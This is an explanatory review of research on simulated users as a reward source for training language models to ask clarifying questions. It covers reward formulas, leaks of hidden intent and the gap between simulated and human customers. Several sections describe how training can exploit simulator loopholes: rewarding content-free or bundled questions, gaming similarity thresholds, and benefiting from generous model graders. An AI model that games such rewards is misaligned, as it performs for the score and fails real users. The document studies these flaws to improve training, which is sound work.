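# Simulated users as a source of reward for training models to ask clarifying questions: their faithfulness and how they are exploited

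## How a simulated user's answers become a training reward

A clarifying question is one that an assistant asks before acting, to get a detail the user left out of the request. Language models tend to guess instead of asking. *COLLABLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) traces this habit to training that rewards each reply on its own, so that an immediate answer scores higher than a question whose benefit comes a turn later. To change this, researchers let the model practise on whole conversations in which a second language model, the user simulator, plays the user. The simulator's instructions contain a hidden intent (the goal and details that the assistant cannot see), and it answers the assistant's questions from that intent. Reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error, then makes the behaviour that earned a high score more likely.

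This arrangement rewards a question if the simulator gives a useful reply. A person might have replied differently, and much of the research on these systems concerns that difference.

### Why researchers simulate the user

Training by trial and error takes many conversations. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to ask questions before it wrote the prompt for an image generator. Each update of the model used 256 conversations (32 attempts at each of eight requests), and a run could last up to 300 updates, or 76,800 conversations. In their tests of the assistant with paid participants, a round took a median of 7.1 minutes and the pay was $12 an hour. At those rates, a full training run with live users would take about 9,000 hours of their time and cost about $109,000 in wages. Live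 users would also be a poor fit for the method because it compares 32 attempts at the same request, and a person who remembers the first attempt cannot answer the other 31 as if they were new.

Recorded conversations can't replace a simulated user, because a transcript contains answers only to the questions somebody asked, and a model in training comes up with different ones. Li, Lipton and colleagues (2016) made this argument for movie booking in *A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues*. They proposed training the system with a simulated user first, then having it continue to learn from real customers.

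User simulation is much older than language models. *Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information Access* (Bernard and Balog, 2024) dates its use in information retrieval to the 1970s. Early dialogue simulators predicted the user's next move from the system's last one and could behave incoherently because they had no goal. Agenda-based simulators, which Li and colleagues adopted from Schatzmann and Young, added a goal and a stack of things still to say. When the system asks about the date, the simulator puts the date on top of the stack, then takes the top item off and says it. Such rules are consistent but slow to write for each new domain. Li and colleagues saw the appeal of simulators learned from data, but warned that a system trained with one could easily learn its loopholes and make failed dialogues look successful. Prompted language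 models later made most of the rules unnecessary. Wu and colleagues, for example, instructed GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to role-play a user with a goal. More recent work also trains the simulator. *MIMESIS* (2026), for example, trains a model on recorded human conversations to predict what the human user wrote next.

### One training episode

*InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example request "book me a flight next week", which no assistant can act on yet because it lacks the date, the departure airport, the budget and the traveller's flexibility. The version used here adds a destination, Lisbon. The user wants to fly there from Manchester on Wednesday for at most £150, but would accept Tuesday or Thursday if that were cheaper. M R and colleagues' training loop uses images, but it would work as follows for this booking.

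1. A language model splits the full intent into separate details, and the procedure hides four of them: day, airport, price limit and flexibility. Each has a yes-or-no check, such as "Does the flight leave from Manchester?"
2. A model rewrites what remains as a natural request, "Book me a flight to Lisbon next week". The assistant receives this sentence and nothing more.
3. The assistant asks, "Which airport do you want to leave from?"
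4. The simulator, whose prompt contains the full intent, replies, "Manchester." Its instructions tell it to answer only what the assistant asked and to volunteer nothing.
5. The question and the answer join the conversation history, and the assistant asks again. In training it gets one question per hidden detail, so four here.
6. The assistant makes the booking.
7. A judge, another prompted model, runs the four checks. Say the assistant spent its last question on seat preference, about which the intent contains nothing, and so never learned of the flexible dates. Three checks pass and the score is 0.75.
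8. The algorithm compares this score with those of the other attempts at the same request and updates the assistant.

In the last step, the algorithm subtracts the mean score from each attempt's score. If four attempts scored 0.75, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25, the mean is 0.5 and their credits are +0.25, 0, 0 and −0.25. The algorithm then raises the probability of every token (word or piece of a word) that the assistant produced in the best attempt, including the wasted question about seats, and lowers the probability of those in the worst. Subtracting the mean also removes most of the credit for easy guesses. If the assistant can infer the price limit from the request alone, nearly all attempts will get it right, so it will do little to separate their scores.

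M R and colleagues describe what this loop approximates in terms of the value of information. For a question a asked after conversation h,

V(a | h) = E_o [ max_y E[U(y) | h, a, o] ] − max_y E[U(y) | h]

where o is the user's answer, y the assistant's final output and U(y) its worth to the user. In words: the best result the assistant can expect once it has the answer, minus the best it can expect now. The outer average runs over possible answers, and during training all of those come from the simulator. The assistant therefore learns what a question is worth when it puts it to somebody who answers like the simulator. Nothing in the loop compares "Manchester" with what a real traveller would have typed.

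### What the score measures

The share of recovered details is a lenient reward for task success, and the strict version is all or nothing. Li and colleagues counted a dialogue as a success only if the system booked the right tickets within the permitted number of turns. By that standard, the 0.75 attempt above earns zero, the same as an attempt that asked nothing. When every attempt at a request gets the same score, the differences from the mean are all zero and the assistant learns nothing from success or failure. Kong and colleagues found that, early in training a 7-billion-parameter model, this happened in 31% and 38% of the groups of attempts on two benchmarks. The figure was 76% on τ²-Bench, a set of airline, retail and telecom service tasks whose conversations often exceed 30 turns. Partial credit eases the problem where designers can list the details in advance and check them one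 by one. With either version, the simulator affects the reward indirectly, because its answers determine what the assistant knows when it acts.

Wu and colleagues score a reply before the conversation is over, by simulating how it might continue. Suppose the assistant has just asked about the airport. The simulator and the assistant play the conversation forward for a few turns, several times, and the question's reward is the average score of those continuations:

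MR(m | t, g) = E_f [ R(t, m, f | g) ]

Here m is the reply, t the conversation so far, f the simulated future and g the user's goal. The score R is the sum of a measure of task success, a penalty for the amount of text, and a language-model judge's rating of how engaging the conversation was. Microsoft's *CollabLLM*, a plain-language account of the method, states that the judge's ratings range from 0 to 1 and that a standard algorithm (PPO or DPO) then updates the model.

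One coding request in the paper shows why looking ahead matters. The user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One reply writes the code at once, on the unfounded assumption that the user wants capitals and common words removed, while the alternative asks about such choices. A judge of immediate helpfulness prefers the code. A test of the result gives both replies zero, since the code is wrong and the question contains none. With two or three turns of simulated future, the question comes out well ahead. The simulator's influence is larger here than with a plain success reward, because the judge reads a conversation of which the simulator wrote half. An eager, articulate simulator can make a mediocre question look productive. (The resulting assistant did also go before 201 human participants, with favourable results overall.)

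A third kind of reward dispenses with the rest of the conversation. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, score a question as soon as the simulator has answered it. The training environment has the user's true goal as a text, G*, of L tokens. The algorithm feeds the model the conversation x and reads off how probable the model finds G*, token by token. It repeats the measurement with the question Q and the answer A added. The reward is the rise in the length-normalised log-probability:

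R = (1/L) [ log P(G*|x,Q,A) − log P(G*|x) ]

Dividing by L keeps the reward comparable between short and long goals. If the assistant asks nothing, the two terms are equal and the reward is zero, while a pointless question can make the reward negative.

In their worked example, a customer wants to exchange black synthetic sneakers in size 6 for grey leather ones in size 10 and to settle the exchange with a particular gift card. At first, the average log-probability per token of the true goal, G*, is −3.26. If the assistant asks the customer to confirm the exchange, the simulator confirms it, the average falls to −3.32 and the reward is −0.05. If the assistant instead asks for the payment method, the simulator names the gift card, the average rises to −2.62 and the reward is 0.65, which means the geometric mean probability of G*'s tokens is 1.9 times what it was before the question. But the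 simulator's answer also described the old shoes, which the question had not asked about. G* mentions them too, so some of the 0.65 may come from that description.

Bayes' theorem makes the simulator's part explicit. Leaving the division by L aside, and assuming that the goal does not depend on the question, Deng and colleagues show that

R = log [ P(A|G*,Q,x) / P(A|Q,x) ]

which is large when the answer is much more probable from a user with this goal than from users in general. The question earns its reward through the answer it draws. A simulator that recited its goal in reply to anything would make every question look excellent, and in preliminary runs with their benchmark's cooperative simulator the training did settle on vague questions, which is why the researchers switched to a stricter one.

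The measured benefit is modest. On τ-Bench, where an agent serves retail and airline customers with software tools, a 1.7-billion-parameter question-asker trained in this way raised the agent's average success rate from 15.4% to 17.8%. The test has 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, so the gain amounts to two more successes in retail and one or two in airline. There was little room for further improvement, because the same agent reached only 18.0% when the user stated everything at the start. Averaged over five agents, the rate rose from 23.6% to 27.3%.

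Kong and colleagues also compute an information gain, but without using the user's true goal. They compare the probability of the assistant's next action given the user's answer with its probability when the placeholder "No information found" replaces the answer. If the user answers "Manchester", a search for flights from Manchester becomes far more probable, and the question about the airport gets the credit. A false answer that redirected the search would earn credit too, so this measure needs to be paired with another reward, and Kong and colleagues add it to one for task success. When they removed the task-success reward, the 7-billion-parameter model's average score across their benchmarks fell from 0.455 to 0.312, not far above the untrained model's 0.267.

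A judge can also grade the question by itself. *SpeakRL* (2025) rewards only the quality of clarifying questions and reports that success on MultiWOZ 2.4, a collection of task-oriented dialogues, rose from 25.6% to 46.2%. A similar reward worked less well for Deng and colleagues, whose judge ranked candidate questions without the simulator's answers. The resulting model matched the information-gain version on retail tasks, but its success rate on airline tasks was 8.0%, compared with 14.3% when no questions were asked. With 50 airline tasks, that is a difference of about three tasks, which is too small to settle whether a judge can recognise a good question before anyone has answered it.

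### Answering and grading

A simulator can both answer the assistant's questions, which determines what information the assistant gets, and grade the result, which determines what counts as success. M R and colleagues use separate prompts for the two jobs but the same model (Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite) for both. The judge receives the assistant's final description and the list of checks, but not the conversation.

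In the movie-booking system of Li and colleagues, the simulator both answered the system's questions and judged whether the booking succeeded. When the system announced that it was ready to book, the simulator checked that its stack was empty and that the tickets met its constraints. This was fairly safe because the check was a fixed rule applied to a stored goal. Giving both roles to a language model is riskier. In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025), the simulated user answers the assistant's questions, then reads the assistant's reply and writes the final answer that the environment scores. It is prompted to rely only on that reply and on its knowledge of what the user meant. If it draws on its own general knowledge instead, the assistant gets credit for information it never supplied.

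Suppose that in the flight example the simulator mistakenly says "Leeds" when the correct departure airport is Manchester. A separate judge that has the correct airport will fail the booking, so the model loses reward even though its question about the airport was sensible. If the simulator also grades the booking and relies on its earlier answer, it will pass the flight from Leeds, and the model will earn reward for a wrong booking.

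### Resemblance and usefulness

Bernard and Balog set different objectives for simulators used in training and in evaluation. For training, the simulator's policy, meaning its way of choosing the next move, should be as similar as possible to that of real users. For evaluation, the simulator should predict how well an assistant would perform with real users. In several cases in their experiments, the simulator that did better on one objective did worse on the other. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, train directly for resemblance by rewarding a simulator when a judge finds its reply hard to tell from what the real user could have written.

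Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, propose another yardstick: train assistants that differ only in the simulator they practised on, and see how each performs with real people. By this standard a simulator may be unlike a person and still be good. People often add things that nobody asked about. M R and colleagues forbid their simulator to do so, and the assistant that practised on it still improved results for 76 human participants. A simulator can also sound human and lose track of its task, which is why *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) scores the two separately when it trains one:

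r = quality × (coverage + naturalness + termination)

Coverage measures how completely the simulator conveys the task. Quality is 0 or 1, so a conversation that fails the basic checks gets no reward, even if it sounds natural.

A simulator's resemblance to real users still matters somewhat to how useful it is for training. When Suh and colleagues tested their assistants with simulators the assistants had not encountered in training, the one trained with a simulator fine-tuned on human messages maintained its performance, but those trained with role-playing models did not.

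## Simulators that reveal what they were not asked

Deng and colleagues, like M R and colleagues, chose a strict simulator to prevent leaks, which are details the simulator reveals that the assistant's question did not ask for. A role-playing simulator answers with the whole hidden intent in its prompt, so often only its instructions stop it from revealing those details.

### What a leak does to the reward

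Suppose the assistant may ask one question before it books the flight to Lisbon, and cannot guess any of the four hidden details (day, airport, price limit and flexibility). In one attempt it asks, "Which airport do you want to leave from?" In the other it asks, "Is there anything else you would like to add?", a content-free question because it names no missing detail. The table shows the share of details each question recovers and, in brackets, the credit left after subtracting the mean of the two attempts.

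| How the simulator answers | Airport question | Content-free question |
|---|---|---|
| Gives only what the question asked for | 0.25 (+0.125) | 0 (−0.125) |
| Recites the full intent in reply to anything | 1 (0) | 1 (0) |
| Answers specific questions narrowly and open ones in full | 0.25 (−0.375) | 1 (+0.375) |

If the simulator reveals everything whichever question it is asked, both questions earn the same reward and the assistant learns no preference between them. If it reveals everything in response to an open question, training makes the assistant more likely to ask that content-free question. The question would work badly for a real traveller who replied "No, that's all" because he hadn't realised that his flexible dates mattered.

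Kong and colleagues checked whether their information-gain reward favoured vague openers, such as "Could you tell me more?", over questions about a specific field, such as an order number. The specific questions earned 0.36 on average and the openers 0.20. The researchers also trained a version without the weighting that shrinks the information reward once attempts differ in task success. In that version, the openers earned more than the specific questions, 0.27 to 0.24. So a reward for informative answers can favour vaguer questions, at least when task success does too little to correct it.

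### How the details get out

A simulated user first reveals information in its opening message, before the assistant has asked anything. If the user opens with "Book me a flight from Manchester to Lisbon next week", asking about the airport gains nothing, and an assistant that books at once already has one detail right. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) measured how much their opening messages reveal. Their benchmark, VagueBench, starts from 4,930 complete requests that people sent to a commercial assistant, with an average of 1.4 goals and 4.6 details each. One version of each request blurs the goal but keeps every detail, and it retains 77.0% of the information. A second version also removes many of the details and retains 18.7%.

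The untrained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, asked a question in at most 2% of these cases. Its answers scored 0.49 for coverage of the user's needs on the first version and 0.38 on the second, compared with 0.58 when it had the complete request. Having all the missing information therefore raised its score by only about 0.09 over the first version, in which the opening only made the goal vague.

Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *IntentRL*, which trains a 7-billion-parameter model to question users before an automated research agent starts on a long report. The model's questions raised report scores by 2.7 to 8.2 points, depending on the research agent, when the researchers removed the constraints from users' requests, but by 1.6 points with the original, detailed requests.

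Later leaks come in the simulator's answers. Most obviously, the simulator may volunteer a detail that the assistant didn't ask for, as when the assistant asks about the airport and the simulator replies, "Manchester, and I'd like to keep it under £150." *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that simulated users volunteer details that real users tend to withhold until asked.

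A simulator can also reveal too much because its designers divided the hidden intent into large pieces. In one of Luo and colleagues' examples, a request to compare ten insurance companies, a single item of the hidden intent covers financing, credibility, five-year growth, dividends and prospects in China. The prompt tells the simulator to pick the item that matches the question and include every detail of that item. A simulator that follows these instructions should therefore answer a question about dividends with all five criteria.

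A simulator can also reveal information when it declines to answer a question. If the assistant asks about seats, the simulator might say, "I don't mind about seats, it's the price and the dates that matter", and the assistant then knows what to ask next. Kong and colleagues rewrote the simulator prompts for several benchmarks. Under their prompt for a task about vague requests, the simulator must not name the details that still need clarifying. But under their prompt for τ²-Bench's airline and retail tasks, a simulated customer who doesn't know something the agent asks for should say so and offer relevant alternatives.

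If a simulator refuses to answer only when it has nothing to disclose on a subject, the assistant can rule that subject out after a refusal, even when the wording gives no hint. A real person who says "I'm not sure", by contrast, may still have a preference and discover it when they see the options.

Some prompts include explicit instructions to volunteer information. ColBench is a benchmark in which an assistant questions a user about a piece of software and then writes the Python code. Kong and colleagues' version of its simulator prompt includes an instruction to acknowledge good progress and "provide additional relevant information". In the booking example, the simulator could respond to a sensible question about the airport by naming the airport, praising the assistant and adding the day of travel. The assistant would then receive the day for seeming to do well, whatever it had asked.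 The prompt offers some protection, because it also instructs the simulator to ask for more specifics when a question is too vague.

Kong and colleagues trained with the benchmark's official prompt and used their own only to test how much the finished assistant depended on its simulated user. Its average ColBench score went from 0.480 to 0.483, so the generous wording made almost no difference to an assistant that had already learned to ask. But their prompt changed several instructions at once, and testing a finished assistant can't show what it would have learned if the bonus had been there from the start.

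### Releasing a detail only when a question matches it

VagueBench replaces a general request for restraint with five rules:

1. If a question matches a hidden detail in meaning, the simulator releases that detail.
2. If it matches nothing, the simulator deflects with a stock phrase such as "you decide for me".
3. The simulator never volunteers a detail, however close the question came to it.
4. It releases each detail once. A repeated question gets the old answer or "I mentioned that earlier", and earns no further credit.
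5. If a question matches several details, the simulator releases all of them in one reply.

The simulator's prompt contains a table of hidden details, each with trigger words and a prepared reply. In the flight example, the airport entry might list the trigger words "airport", "depart" and "leave from", with the reply "Manchester". The content-free question matches no entry, so the simulator deflects and reveals none of the details, as in the first row of the table above.

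A language model, GLM-5.1, decides what counts as a match in the same step in which it writes the reply, with access to the whole table, so the third rule still depends on the model following it. Zhang and colleagues ran three checks with human annotators, one of which tested whether an automatic extractor correctly identified the details in a reply. The extractor's agreement with the annotators was about 0.8 on Cohen's κ, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. None of the three checks tested whether the question had asked for those details, so they can't distinguish an answer from a leak.

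A vague question can still match a specific detail. In the researchers' own example, "any requirements for your meal?" gets the simulated user to reveal that a restaurant booking is for a business dinner. The model can also miss a match. If the assistant asks the traveller whether cost is a concern and the model fails to match the question to the price limit, the stock reply "no particular preference" is false, and the assistant may book a £300 flight as a result.

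Hidden details can also influence training without passing through the simulator. To produce training questions, Zhang and colleagues showed GLM-5.1 the details that were still missing and had it propose several questions at each point of a conversation. The assistant trained on these questions but never saw the details. The training objective multiplies the log-probability of each question by exp(A/β), where A is how far the question's reward lies above the average and β is a constant. Because this weight is always positive, the method trains the assistant to copy all the proposed questions, with more weight on the better ones. The researchers maintain, however, that the assistant learns by comparing good questions with bad ones and does not simply copy the stronger model.

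The assistant may therefore learn to ask well-aimed questions that only someone who already knew the answer could have thought of. This can't directly inflate its test scores, because no one helps it during the test. There is also some evidence that the skill is general, since the success rate on MultiWOZ 2.4, which was not used in training, rose from 11.4% to 24.7%.

Luo and colleagues screen each question before the language model answers it. A smaller model turns sentences into lists of numbers (embeddings) and uses them to score how similar two sentences are, with 1 as the maximum. If the new question's similarity to the conversation so far exceeds 0.92, the simulator objects that the question is repetitive. If its similarity to the hidden intents is below 0.8, the simulator calls it unimportant or irrelevant. Gemini 3 Pro answers only the questions that pass both tests.

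The thresholds take little compute to apply and give the same result every time, but similar wording is a rough measure of whether two sentences concern the same detail. A paraphrase that scores 0.90 counts as new. "Which airport do you want to leave from?" and "I want to fly from Manchester" concern the same detail and might still fall below 0.8, and Luo and colleagues do not report how often the test makes such errors. The thresholds determine whether the simulator answers, but they do little to limit how much it reveals, because Gemini's prompt contains the complete list of intents and an instruction to include every detail of the one it picks.

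They also set penalties in training. A good question earns at most 3 points, while the first repeated question loses 4. By the published formula, the first irrelevant question has no penalty, because the deduction equals the number of earlier irrelevant questions. Without the penalties, the assistant's questions covered a smaller share of the hidden intents, and a smaller share of its questions matched one. One measure fell from 36.4% to 12.7% and the other from 27.5% to 15.8%, but the paper is inconsistent about which is which. On prepared dialogues the quality score was 2.43 with or without penalties, so the fault appeared only in live exchanges. Those exchanges used the same kind of simulator as the training, so part of the benefit may be skill at satisfying the simulator's thresholds.

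### Several questions in one

The fifth VagueBench rule stops the simulator from answering only half of a question like "Which city, and what's the occasion?", which would unfairly make the assistant look inefficient. But the rule also rewards the assistant for asking everything at once. The question "Which airport and day do you want, what's your limit, and could you travel on another day?" matches all four hidden details of the flight, so the simulator has to reveal them together.

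Zhang and colleagues' reward favours this in two ways. The return for a whole conversation is

R = F1 − λL

where F1 is the coverage of the final answer, L the number of questions and λ the cost of each. Four separate questions about the flight lead to the same final answer as the bundle but cost 3λ more. Each question also earns an immediate reward of α·min(n, δ), where n is the number of new details it recovers, α a constant and δ a cap. The cap limits the advantage of a bundle without removing it.

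Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the immediate reward encourages the model to pack several details into a question, but its measured effect is small. When they removed the reward, the number of details recovered per question fell from 0.76 to 0.68 for requests with a blurred goal and from 0.87 to 0.85 for the vaguer ones. Even with the reward, the model recovered fewer than one detail per question on average. A stronger reward or longer training could change that, and detecting the change would require reading the questions.

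Luo and colleagues instead reward asking one question at a time. Their reward for an acceptable question is twice a content score plus a format score, and the format score is 1 for one question, 0.5 for two and 0 for more. With a content score of 0.8, the reward is 2.6 for one question, 2.1 for two and 1.6 for three. The content score counts only the hidden intent that the question matches best, so matching a second intent adds nothing.

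The judge that assigns the format score is a language model told mainly to count question marks, so the bundled question about the flight, which has only one, could pass as a single question. This does limited harm in their set-up, because a bundle that passes earns no more than its best part would earn alone. With VagueBench's reward, the same judge would let the model earn the full extra reward from bundling.

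### Making disclosure depend on trust

Matching rules assume that a user will answer any relevant question. In some conversations, though, people hold back until they trust the listener, and Liu and colleagues built a simulator that behaves this way. They wanted to prevent an agent from scoring well just by asking a lot of questions. The simulator tests companion agents, which are chatbots that offer emotional company, and was not used to train assistants to ask clarifying questions.

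The simulator's personal material has three depths: facts, feelings and deep vulnerabilities. Five gates, which open in order, control what the simulator may disclose, though it never has to disclose anything. The first is open from the start, and the second opens after a relevant open question or a natural turn in the conversation. The third opens when the agent accurately reflects what the user feels, without judgement or overriding advice, and the fourth opens when the agent keeps this up for at least two exchanges. The fifth opens only if the agent has also responded well to a disclosure about feelings. Feelings become available at the third gate and deep vulnerabilities at the fifth. Lecturing the user closes one gate and makes the simulator evasive about the subject. A bland reply sends the conversation back to the second gate, so late in the conversation it loses the agent more access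 than a lecture does.

To teach this behaviour, Liu and colleagues generated conversations in which the same persona met attentive and clumsy agents. They measured the share of personas that revealed feelings to a good agent but not to a bad one, and subtracted the share that did the reverse. The difference was 61 percentage points for a simulator trained on the generated conversations and 8 for one trained only on real conversations. Good agents were rare in the real data, at 2.28% of rated conversations, and the same user seldom met both kinds.

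In a further test, the researchers removed the statements about which gate and what kind of evasion belonged to each piece of material, trained simulators on the otherwise unchanged conversations, and used them to rank twelve companion agents. At both model sizes, the largest change in rank was three places, compared with at most one when the reference run was repeated with a new random seed. No agent's score changed detectably, so average scores would not have revealed that the simulators now favoured different agents. The simulators' own gating hardly changed either, and at the larger size the version without the statements met the researchers' criterion for equivalence to the original.

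One repeat run gives little evidence about noise, and a change in ranking doesn't show which ranking is right. It is also not clear that people follow the ladder. In real conversations, deep material appeared more often after a gate had opened, but the gates did not predict how deep a person eventually went.

A simulator for flight booking would not need most of this apparatus, because travellers have no reason to hide their departure airport. But they may well keep their maximum price from a seller until they have seen some fares, and a simulator that states £150 on request would miss this. Liu and colleagues sketch how gates might work outside companionship but do not test these ideas.

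### Keeping the secret from the simulator

Designers might also withhold the most sensitive information from the simulator, since it can't reveal what it doesn't have. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (Zhu, Li and Mao, 2026) tested this in medicine. In the benchmarks it examined, an AI agent receives a patient's case and can order tests. If the real patient never had a test, a simulator invents the result, often with the final diagnosis in its prompt. This simulator plays the laboratory rather than the user, but its answers may also give away the solution.

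Using records of 27,489 emergency admissions, the researchers trained classifiers on real laboratory results to pick the diagnosis from 50 groups, then applied them to simulated results. If a simulator leaked the diagnosis, the classifiers should have been more accurate when the simulator was given it. Across five simulators, providing the diagnosis raised the classifiers' accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points.

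The type of simulator mattered much more. General models guided only by a prompt preserved 16–32% of the diagnostic signal in real results, while DiagGym, a model trained on hospital records, preserved 72%. With a more flexible classifier, the gap narrowed to 43–62% against 76%. The prompted simulators' main fault was thus that their results gave the agent too little diagnostic information.

Hiding the diagnosis changed so little partly because the simulator still had the patient's history from the discharge summary, which doctors write after they know the diagnosis. A text classifier could name the diagnosis from that history alone in 55.9% of cases. Similarly, deleting "Manchester" from the flight simulator's prompt would not hide the city if the prompt still gave the traveller's home address there.

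The audit does not entirely rule out that simulators reveal information they were not asked for. In 175 cases where laboratory tests usually settle the diagnosis, one agent was 4.0 points more accurate with a simulator that had the history and diagnosis than with one that had only the patient's sex and main complaint. Zhu and colleagues chose this comparison after the main results, and their planned test with agents was inconclusive because the agent barely used the laboratory results.

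The opening text had by far the largest effect. Four language models named the right diagnosis in 25.4% of cases when given a description based on what the hospital recorded on arrival and the patient's earlier history. They did so in 39.7% of cases with summaries of the kind the benchmarks use, and in 45.3% with the full discharge history. Deleting the names of diseases did not narrow the gap, because words such as "melena" (black stools from internal bleeding) pointed to the answer just as well. A planned replication on other patients found gaps of 11.1 and 18.1 points.

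These gaps are upper bounds on the leak, because the records contain no notes of what patients said on arrival, and a doctor could have learned some of the extra information by asking. That information still matters for a benchmark of clarifying questions, because the agent no longer needs to ask for what the opening text supplies. Six agents that could order tests also scored higher with the benchmark summaries, by 7.2 points on average, though their ranking hardly changed. Zhu and colleagues recommend writing the opening text only from what was on record when the patient arrived.

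## Simulators that cooperate more than people do

A simulator that volunteers nothing can still be easier to deal with than a person if it answers every question politely, clearly and in full. Two research teams measured the difference by having people play the customer in place of the simulator. Both used τ-Bench, the customer-service benchmark on which Deng and colleagues tested their question-asking model. In each task, the customer follows written instructions, such as to return an air purifier. When the conversation ends, a fixed rule compares the company's database with the correct result.

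### People in the simulator's place

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) gave 451 adults in the United States the instructions that the simulator would normally get. Three separate groups worked through the same 165 retail and airline tasks, which produced 495 conversations. Then 31 language models played the same customers. Of these, 27 were general models prompted to role-play, and four were specialised models trained to imitate users or to sound human. The agent was always GPT-5.2, so apart from chance, differences in its success came from the customer.

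The researchers used GPT-5 to grade how well each human participant had played the part, including whether they had made a reasonable effort, and kept only the conversations that passed. One researcher checked 51 of these grades and accepted 40 of the conversations, 6 of which GPT-5 had rejected. Real customers include careless and unhelpful people, so the filter may have made the human sample too cooperative and the measured gap too small.

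### The User-Sim Index

To compare simulators, the researchers combined six scores into one number from 0 to 100:

USI = [ D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval ] / 6

- D1, communication style, covers the length of the customer's turns, polite phrases, dashes and repetition.
- D2, information pattern, covers the length of the opening message, the share of the customer's words that come in the first two turns (front-loading), and the number of identifiers, such as order numbers and email addresses, in each turn.
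- D3, clarification, covers how often the customer sounds unsure or certain, asks a question or pushes back.
- D4, error reaction, covers emotional language, accusations and changes of plan.
- ECE, the expected calibration error, is the average gap between the agent's success rate with the simulator and with people, across groups of tasks of similar difficulty.
- Eval is the agreement between the simulator's ratings and people's ratings in a survey about the conversation.

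D1 to D4 are averages of simple counts. If a feature has the value M for the simulator and H for people, its score is

Dice = 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

which is 100 when the two values are equal. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns and people in 15.3%, so its score for politeness is 48. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's turns had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's, and its score for short turns is 7.

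The three groups of people scored 92.9 when the researchers compared them with one another. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, and the worst, one of the specialised models, scored 46.5. GPT-4o-mini, which Wu and colleagues used as their training simulator, scored 67.8. Stronger models were not reliably better simulators, except within OpenAI's GPT series. For example, Google's older Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 73.3, while its newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.9.

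These scores are less exact than they look. An appendix repeats the table with different values for calibration error, and in that version GPT-4o-mini scores 72.1 and people score 92.7. DeepSeek-V3.1 is the highest-scoring model in both versions, with 76.0.

### How the simulated customers made the work easier

With people as customers, the agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations. With most of the general models as customers, it succeeded more often, in up to 77.8% of conversations. The researchers call this an "easy mode" and attribute it to simulated customers who supply everything at the start, tolerate mistakes and never act impatient.

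In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier, and the agent asks for a name, a postcode and, if possible, the order number. The human participant typed only the name and postcode. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave both details in full sentences and added that it didn't remember the order number. Its conversation took three turns and the person's took eight, but terseness was not the only reason for the difference. An identity check also failed in the person's conversation, and the agent had to ask again.

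The evidence for front-loading is weaker than the evidence for politeness. GPT-4o scored 84.4 on information pattern but only 31.5 on communication style, and many of the other role-playing models had a similar imbalance. The researchers' main example of a customer who gives too much information at once is UserLM-8B, a specialised model that gave 4.8 identifiers per turn, compared with 2.6 for people. The measure of front-loading also depends on conversation length. A customer who finishes after three turns must have said most of their words in the first two or three, even if they only answered what the agent asked.

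Uncertainty is hard to measure by counting words. As a simulated user, GPT-4o used hedging phrases in 14.6% of its turns, twice the human rate. In a task about exchanging a luggage set for a red one, it questioned whether it was "cursed with bad luck today", though its goal was clear. A customer who is truly undecided needs a different response, perhaps a list of options, but counting words like "maybe" does not distinguish that customer from one who only sounds unsure.

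When the agent made mistakes, people tended to become curt. In an airline task, one participant repeated that the agent had the wrong reservation, while GPT-4o apologised, asked for help and suggested something else the agent could do meanwhile. Across all turns, GPT-4o changed its plan in 19.1% and people in 8.4%. People also made more accusations than any simulator, some about having to answer the same question twice. These counts include turns where the agent had done nothing wrong, so they don't isolate reactions to errors.

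The four specialised simulators gave the agent lower success rates than people did. The researchers attribute this to poor instruction-following, citing the models' low index scores, though it could also be read as a sign of realism. Some conversations fit the researchers' explanation, such as those in which UserLM-8B introduced itself as the customer-service agent. The index scores are weaker support, because CoSER-8B, the best of the four, scored 66.9, above 14 of the 27 general models. Settling the question would require checking how often each model left out or changed part of its instructions.

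### Simulators as graders

After each conversation, participants rated the agent in a survey, and language models rated the same conversations. The researchers looked most closely at GPT-5.1, whose agreement with people was about average. It rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did, on a scale with only three options, and rated willingness to use the agent again 0.83 points higher out of five. It rated task completion slightly lower than people did, by 0.15 points.

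A generous grader can distort training if it favors some attempts over others, for example a friendly conversation that ends in the wrong booking. A bonus that every attempt receives cancels out when the algorithm subtracts the mean. The average differences do not measure how often graders are unevenly generous, but they are a reason to check any reward that includes a model's rating of the conversation, as Wu and colleagues' does.

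Participants also disagreed with the benchmark's fixed rule. They judged 70.6% of the conversations that earned zero reward to have been successful, and 33% of those that earned full reward to have failed or only partly succeeded. The rule accepts only one final state of the database, so an agent that solves the problem in another acceptable way fails. But participants could not see the database, and some may have believed an agent that had changed the wrong order. When a clarifying question prevents such a mistake, the database may be a better basis for reward than the customer's judgment, because a customer who never learns of the mistake can't know that the question helped.

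### Prompting for a more difficult customer

Designers might try to correct an overly agreeable simulator by instructing it to be less agreeable. Sim2Real tested this with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks, using a persona prompt that told the model to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask for clarification, push back and show frustration after errors.

| Measure | People | Standard prompt | Persona prompt |
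|---|---|---|---|
| Polite turns | 11.0% | 44.0% | 28.0% |
| Words that come in the first two turns | 32.0% | 43.0% | 38.0% |
| Turns that express uncertainty | 6.0% | 7.0% | 13.0% |
| Turns with a dash | 1.7% | 59.0% | 73.0% |
| Turns that express emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Turns with a change of plan | 12.0% | 8.0% | 6.0% |
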